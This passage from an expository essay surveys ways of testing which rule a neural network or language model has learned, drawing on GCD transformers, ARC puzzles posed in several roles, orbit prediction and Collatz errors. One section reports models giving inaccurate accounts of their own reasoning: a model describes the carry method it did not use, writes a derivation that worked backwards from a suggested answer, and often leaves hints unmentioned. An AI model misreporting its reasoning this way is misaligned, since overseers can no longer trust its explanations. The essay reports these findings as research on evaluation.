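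With numbers in base 10, the best network answered 84.7% of new random pairs correctly. Charton also tested it on pairs chosen so that every GCD from 1 to 100 came up about equally often. It was right for only 13 of the 100 values: 1, 2, 4, 5, 8, 10, 16, 20, 25, 40, 50, 80 and 100.

The first score is high because small GCDs are so common. A random pair has a GCD of k with probability 6/(π²k²), which is 60.8% for 1 and 15.2% for 2. Adding up the probabilities for the 13 values gives 84.3%, almost exactly the network's score. (Charton's own estimate for base 10 is 88.6%, but the formula behind it seems to combine the contributions of 2 and 5 incorrectly.)

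All 13 values are products of 2s and 5s, the prime factors of 10. Any whole number is a multiple of 10 plus its last digit, as in 45 = 4 × 10 + 5. Since 5 divides 10, it divides the whole number exactly when it divides the last digit. The same is true of 2, and the last two digits similarly determine whether 4 or 25 divides a number. But 3 does not divide 10, so the last digit does not determine whether a number is a multiple of 3. For example, 15 and 25 both end in 5, but only 15 is a multiple of 3.

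The numbers 45 and 75 are a small example, since most of the numbers in training had six digits. Both end in 5, so 5 divides both and 2 divides neither. Their last two digits show that 25 divides 75 but not 45. The largest common divisor that can be found from the endings is therefore 5, although the GCD is 15. The base-10 network answered 5 for every test pair whose GCD was 15. It also answered 10 when the GCD was 30, and 1 when it was 7. For 40 and 60, the endings give 20, which is the correct GCD.

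Changing the base in which we write two numbers can change their last digits but not their GCD. The next table shows the same pair in four bases, with the answer that the network trained in each base gave when the GCD was 15. Commas separate the digits in bases above 10.

| Base | 45 | 75 | What the endings reveal | Answer | Accuracy on random pairs | GCDs right, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
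| 2 | 101101 | 1001011 | Neither is even | 1 | 81.6% | 7 |
| 10 | 45 | 75 | 5 divides both | 5 | 84.7% | 13 |
| 30 | 1, 15 | 2, 15 | 15 divides both | **15** | 94.7% | 27 |
| 31 | 1, 14 | 2, 13 | 31 divides neither | 1 | 61.3% | 2 |

The most revealing comparison is between bases 30 and 31. Numbers are about equally long in both, so the two tasks should be about equally hard for a learner that calculates the GCD. But the last digit in base 30 shows whether 2, 3 or 5 divides the number, while in base 31, which is prime, it shows only whether 31 does. The base-31 network did barely better than always answering 1, which would score 60.8%. Larger networks did no better, even with about 700 million parameters.

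Charton trained a new network for each base, but changing the base is still informative because base 31 offers no replacement cue of similar strength. For each GCD, the base-10 network gave nearly every pair the same answer, the largest of its 13 values that divides the true GCD. This pattern rules out a general difficulty with the numerals, and it means that someone who knows the substitute rule can predict the network's wrong answers as well as its right ones.

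### Right up to 28

Charton later got better results by training networks on as many one-digit numbers as six-digit ones, instead of choosing numbers uniformly up to a million. In base 2401, the best network then scored 99.1% on random pairs and was right for 73 of the 100 GCDs. Since 2401 is 7 × 7 × 7 × 7, the last digits reveal divisibility by 7 but not by 2, 3 or 5. The network had therefore learned something beyond reading the last digits.

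The network gave the right answer for every GCD from 1 to 28. It answered 1 when the GCD was 29 or any larger prime below 100. A tester who stopped at 28 would have found no errors, just as a tester who stopped at 56 would find none with quus. But this rule has an ordinary explanation. Networks of this kind learn small primes first, and only about one random pair in 1,400 has a GCD of 29, so training provides few examples.

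A tester's chance of noticing the network's errors depends on how they choose the items. The network gets 0.9% of random pairs wrong, so it has about a 7% chance of getting 300 in a row right. If the pairs are chosen so that every GCD from 1 to 100 is equally likely, it gets 27% wrong, and its chance of getting even 20 in a row right is about 0.2%.

Random sampling also gives some protection against rival rules that nobody has thought of. Any rule that is wrong on at least 1% of the items in a source has less than a 5% chance of getting all 300 items in a random sample right, because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049. But this applies only to the source the tester samples. Quus, for example, is wrong on 67.5% of pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 but never on pairs from 0 to 56. The same limit applies when a model trained on published templates answers new questions from those templates.

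Passing a test therefore rules out reliance on certain cues, and only over the range tested. If the base-2401 network had taken only a test with GCDs up to 28, its perfect score would have shown that it was neither always answering 1 nor relying on the last digits alone. The score would have been no evidence that the network could recognise a GCD of 29.

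## Further evidence about which rule was learned

More pairs with GCDs up to 28 would not show whether a learner can handle a GCD of 29, but other evidence might. The tester can ask the learner to use the rule in a different role, ask it to state the rule, teach it something new that depends on the rule, or study its wrong answers.

### Using the rule in other roles

Someone who has worked out the rule behind a puzzle can usually spot a wrong solution or make up another puzzle of the same kind. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested whether language models can do this with coloured-grid puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). The solver sees a few pairs of grids, infers the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. In one puzzle, each row of a three-by-three grid has one grey cell, and the rule fills the row with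 a colour that depends on the grey cell's position.

Beger and colleagues gave models the same example pairs but asked for five other things, each in a separate conversation.

| Role | Task | In the grey-cell puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that carries out the rule | Find each grey cell and fill its row |
| Classification | Judge five new pairs, with all five judgments correct | Reject a pair with a wrongly coloured row |
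| Generation | Make a new pair that follows the rule | Draw a new grid and its coloured version |
| Editing | Repair a pair that breaks the rule | Recolour the wrong row |
| Inversion | Find an input that gives a stated output | Put the grey cells back |

The next table gives the percentage of 400 public puzzles on which each model succeeded, averaged over two runs.

| Model | Usual test | Definition | Classification | Generation | Editing | Inversion | All five roles |
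|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.1 | 79.2 | 75.9 | 88.0 | 85.8 | 88.2 | 58.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.2 | 73.6 | 83.8 | 77.2 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 46.6 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 63.4 | 64.5 | 63.5 | 71.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 | 38.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 | 66.8 | 71.5 | 78.9 | 88.2 | 91.0 | 37.6 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 72.9 | 56.6 | 42.4 | 64.6 | 68.6 | 76.6 | 20.6 |

The last column includes puzzles that a model failed on the usual test, so it gives only an upper limit on the share of solved puzzles that the model also passed in all five roles. That limit is 55% for GPT-5.4 (46.6 out of 84.2), 65% for Gemini, 61% for Kimi, 43% for Claude and 28% for MiniMax. Kimi solved the fewest puzzles on the usual test but passed all five roles about as often as Claude, so the usual score was a poor guide to performance across all five roles.

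On 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote, the models solved between 17% and 64% but passed all five roles on only 1% to 8%. The researchers had no human score to compare this with, as they had checked only that at least one colleague could solve each puzzle in the usual way. Newer models have since replaced these five, which mostly ran at low reasoning effort. Effort matters, since Claude's score for all five roles on the public puzzles fell from 37.6% to 21.8% when it could not reason at length first.

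A learner that has the rule but slips in 10% of its answers will pass all five roles only 59% of the time (0.9⁵), so a low score in the last column is not in itself evidence of a missing rule. To see how much the change of role mattered, Beger and colleagues retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles where it had passed every role. Trying each role once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while trying a single role five times exposed one in 20.2%. Without the generation role, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of these failures therefore look like slips that any repeated test would have found. But the choice of puzzles favours that result, because GPT-5.4 was least likely to have a gap in a particular role on puzzles where it had already passed every role.

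GPT-5.4's programs for these 20 puzzles support the same conclusion, since they stayed correct on up to 10,000 further grids. Yet on 15 of the 20 puzzles, the model failed at least one other role in ten new attempts, so it could write out the complete rule and still sometimes misapply it.

Beger and colleagues also report that models "frequently contradict their own formalized rule". When a model had written a program that fit a puzzle's examples but gave a wrong answer in another role, the answer agreed with the program only 21% of the time. This is less striking than it sounds, because a correct program will disagree with almost any wrong answer, and the model could not see its program when it answered. The cases where they agreed are more informative. In most of them, the program must have followed a different rule that also fit the examples, and the model's answer followed that rule too.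 Perhaps a fifth of the errors therefore came from reading the puzzle differently.

### Stating the rule

The models that wrote these programs had the examples in front of them, so they may have worked out the rule only when asked for it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, took the examples away. They retrained GPT-3.5, a model that is now obsolete, on the answers of 19 functions:

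| Type | Functions |
|---|---|
| Add or subtract | x + 5, x + 14, x − 1, x − 11 |
| Multiply | −x, 3x, 4x, 3x/2, 7x/4 |
| Divide and round down | x/3, x/4 |
| Remainder | After division by 2, after division by 3 |
| True or false | Is x at least 3? Is x even? |
| Multiply, then add | 3x + 2, −5x + 3 |
| Other | x unchanged, the larger of x and −2 |

Each function had a name of six random letters. A typical training example was a short program that printed one function's output for one number, such as 6 for 19 if the function divides by 3 and rounds down. The researchers then asked the model what each function computes and ran the code it wrote in reply. No training example had asked for a definition, and the prompt contained no solved examples.

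GPT-3.5 gave a correct definition about 65% of the time for x − 1 and never for x + 5. It defined most of the simpler functions correctly at least some of the time, but struggled with those that multiply and then add. To estimate how often it would give the right definition by luck, Treutlein and colleagues asked about the other functions and counted how often the same definition came up. A model that named one of the 19 functions at random would be right about 5% of the time. In a second experiment with larger constants, the model could define functions such as x + 883, which it is very unlikely to have guessed.

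The model might have stored only separate examples, then recalled some of them and worked out the rule when asked. Treutlein and colleagues think this is unlikely, because GPT-3.5 did worse overall when they put up to 200 examples in the prompt instead of retraining it. They did not let it write out intermediate steps in either case. The retrained model could also combine the functions in new ways, though not well. It beat the baseline by 20 percentage points when adding or subtracting the outputs of two functions, and by 6 points when applying one function to the output of another.

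Failing to state a rule is much weaker evidence. For x + 5, the model often answered x + 1, x + 2 or x + 3, so it had apparently recognised the type of function but could not name the constant. Nobody knows why it did so much better with x − 1. *Connecting the Dots* is no longer the only evidence that models can state what they have learned. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) mentions a 2025 finding that language models can describe behaviour they were trained to show.

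### When the stated method is not the one used

A learner that defines a function correctly may still use some other method to calculate its answers. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that this happens in language models. In its arithmetic example, Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, calculated 36 + 59. The model combined components that do addition with others that work like a lookup table, such as one for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When asked how it had got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one, and didn't mention the lookup.

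In another of their examples, the prompt gave a trigonometry problem and suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote out a calculation that ended in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from that answer to get an intermediate value of 0.8.

Barez and colleagues consider the account of 36 + 59 incomplete but say it could still be useful if someone checks it. They consider the trigonometry account misleading because it presents a derivation that did not produce the answer. Such omissions were common in early reasoning models. When a suggested answer in the prompt influenced the model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Other researchers have warned that such tests can overstate the problem. The rule people state can also differ from the one they follow, as with the three children who told Kuenne the right rule seconds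 after failing to follow it.

The gap is a problem for tests that grade the stated rule. In *A2RBench*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2026) had models solve abstract puzzles and explain the rule they had found. The best model solved 39.8% of a sample, compared with 68.5% for people. A language model then sorted the correct answers by the quality of their explanations. If the examples turn [1, 2] into [2, 4] and [3, 4] into [6, 8], "double each number" counts as true generalisation, a needlessly complicated rule that also fits counts as inferior, and an explanation without a valid general rule counts as surface fitting. Ma and colleagues compared the sorting with human judgments, but people can't tell from the explanations how the model reached its answer either.

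### Learning something new from the same structure

A tester can avoid relying on the learner's own account by teaching it a new task for which the rule would be useful. In their orbit experiment, Vafa and colleagues did this by retraining a model that predicted orbits to predict forces instead. Before that, the model had learned from 10 million simulated sequences and predicted positions almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect). Its squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than if it had repeated the planet's last position.

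Good orbit predictions do not require Newton's laws. Kepler predicted orbits accurately from the shape of an ellipse before Newton explained them with a force. But a learner that uses Newton's laws has to keep track of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which together make up the *state*. Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model did so in this way:

1. They made 100 small sets of 100 examples. In each set, the answer to every example was a simple function of the state, such as a weighted sum of its parts.
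2. They retrained a separate copy of the model on each set.
3. They compared the copies' answers to new examples. If the model relies on the state, two moments with nearly the same state should get nearly the same answer from any one copy.

The copies often gave different answers for very similar states and similar answers for very different ones. For the force predictions, a search for the best-fitting formula gave a different result in each of five samples of solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), where m₁ is one of the masses. This formula does not depend on distance and always lies between 0.54 and 1, whereas the real force falls to a quarter when the distance doubles.

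However, a formula search always returns some formula, and erratic predictions can produce a different one each time. The five formulas are good evidence that the predictions did not follow Newton's law, but much weaker evidence that the model learned five different laws.

The orbits may also have contained too little information. In the main simulation, planets were far lighter than their sun and did not affect each other, so a planet's path revealed almost nothing about its own mass, which the force depends on. Vafa and colleagues partly dealt with this by including two force values from every test system in the retraining data, so that only the distance still varied within a system. They also trained a new model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions reveal both masses, but the formula that best fit its force predictions was still wrong.

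The "oracle" they used for comparison did recover Newton's law in all five samples, just by averaging the answers of the two examples with the most similar states. But the transformer's task was harder, because it first had to extract the state from a list of positions.

A smaller experiment in the same paper gives the strongest reason for caution. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet with ten force values, without saying that the values were forces, and asked them to predict the rest. Most of the predictions were poor. These language models could have stated Newton's law if asked, so a learner can know a law and still fail this kind of test because it does not recognise that the law applies.

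The results for the board game Othello are also mixed. One measure was how consistently a transformer gave the same answer to different games that led to the same board. A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1, and one without that training scored 0.71. But when the researchers taught both to judge which player had more pieces, the Othello-trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and the other 75.4%. Training on Othello had evidently provided a lot of information about the board that the consistency measure did not detect.

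*From Kepler to Newton* (2026), a follow-up on the orbit experiment, says the reason for the failure is still unclear and asks which built-in assumptions the transformer lacked. An earlier network with Newton's laws of motion built in recovered the law of gravity from orbits. The original result therefore shows only that this transformer did not have the Newtonian state in a form it could readily reuse, not that orbits are insufficient for learning the law.

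### Reading the pattern of errors

Wrong answers are often available without any further experiment. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, used them to work out what small transformers had learned about a calculation based on the Collatz sequence. The calculation starts with an odd number and has two stages:

1. While the number n is odd, replace it with (3n + 1)/2.
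2. Then halve it until it is odd again.

Starting from 7, the first stage takes three steps, giving 11, 17 and 26, and the second takes one, giving the answer, 13. The *loop lengths* are therefore 3 and 1.

Charton and Narayanan trained 56 transformers on about 300 million examples each, with starting numbers up to a trillion. Each transformer received its numbers in a different base, from 2 to 57. Accuracy on new numbers ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 24 and 32. During training, accuracy jumped from one level to the next, and these levels were nearly the same in every base.

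The loop lengths explain the levels. Half of all odd numbers take one step in the first stage, a quarter take two, and so on. The second stage follows the same pattern independently. So 1 in every 2ᵃ⁺ᵇ odd numbers has loop lengths a and b. The networks learned one pair of lengths after another, starting with the most common.

| Loop lengths learned | Share of odd numbers | Bases that stopped there | Measured accuracy |
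|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 25% | 3 | 25% |
| Also 2 and 1 | 37.5% | 11 | 37% |
| Also 1 and 2, 3 and 1 | 56.3% | 5, 13, 19 and others | 55–57% |
| Also 1 and 3, 2 and 2, 4 and 1 | 71.9% | 7, 21, 27 and others | 70–72% |

The base-11 network, for instance, was right for more than 96% of numbers in each class it had learned and for less than 1% in every other class.

A score of 71% could come from a learner that estimates every answer roughly, one that guesses on the hard cases, or one that has a rule for only some cases. The wrong answers show which kind of learner it was. The correct answer is always odd, yet 88% of the base-27 network's errors were even numbers, far more than guessing would produce. About three quarters of its errors were the correct answer multiplied by exactly 2, 4, 8 or another small power of 2. The network had done the first stage correctly and then stopped halving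 too soon.

The number 149 illustrates the pattern. One step in the first stage gives 224, and five halvings in the second give 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7. After a one-step first stage, the base-27 network had learned second stages of at most three halvings, so it would answer 28 instead of 7. When the first stage was too long for a network, the network usually answered as if that stage had the longest length it had learned and the second had a length of one. A few such rules account for at least 85% of the answers, even on the numbers that were hardest for the networks.

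Because the answers can have a dozen digits, a guess would almost never exactly match the result of a calculation with the wrong number of repetitions, so these matches are strong evidence of what the networks computed. The networks had learned the arithmetic, but not a general way to decide how many times to repeat it. This was true even of the most accurate ones. The base-24 network failed on every test number that needed 11 or more steps in the first stage. Only about one odd number in 1,000 needs that many, so a short random test would probably have missed the problem.

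The errors also show that the base-26 network learned a surface regularity in addition to the partial rule. Every answer in training was odd, and in an even base a number is odd exactly when its last digit is odd. The network's wrong answers were often close to 2, 4 or 8 times the correct one, but slightly off, so that they also ended in an odd digit.

Networks that did the whole calculation in odd bases distinguished several pairs of loop lengths, though how they did so is still unknown. Asking only for the lengths would have given a different impression. When Charton and Narayanan trained other networks to report just the two lengths, without the calculation, those networks always answered 1 and 1 in odd bases and scored 25%.

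### Costs and what each kind of evidence can rule out

| Evidence | What it takes | What the best result rules out | What can still mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other roles | Several questions per item, and a program that checks new answers | A procedure that only turns inputs into answers | Slips that look like missing knowledge |
| Stated rule | One question, plus retraining if the examples must be out of sight | A store of separate examples with no summary of them | The learner may calculate in another way |
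| New learning | Many retrained copies and access to the model | Habits that work only for the original task | The learner may not see that the rule applies |
| Error pattern | Existing wrong answers and expert knowledge of the task | Guessing, rough estimation and many rival rules | The learner may make too few errors to study |

Practical limits often determine which method a tester can use. Treutlein and colleagues left GPT-4 out of the functions experiment because retraining it was too expensive, and Vafa and colleagues could not retrain the commercial models. Beger and colleagues could reuse other people's programs for nearly all the public puzzles, but had to write their own for the 50 new ones.

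Studying the errors is usually the easiest place to start, provided that the answers are detailed enough. If a network answers 28 instead of 7, a tester can learn a lot about how it got there. When the task is to decide whether a number is squarefree, the only possible wrong answer is the opposite of the right one, so a tester would have to look at which numbers the learner gets wrong. If a learner has a perfect score, there are no errors to study, and it is more useful to test it in a new role or on a new task.

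Examining a network's internals is more direct but does not always show which rule it learned. Ye and colleagues confirmed their account of off-by-one addition by disabling the attention heads involved, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) gives examples from a small network trained on XOR in which more than one internal explanation fits the same behaviour.
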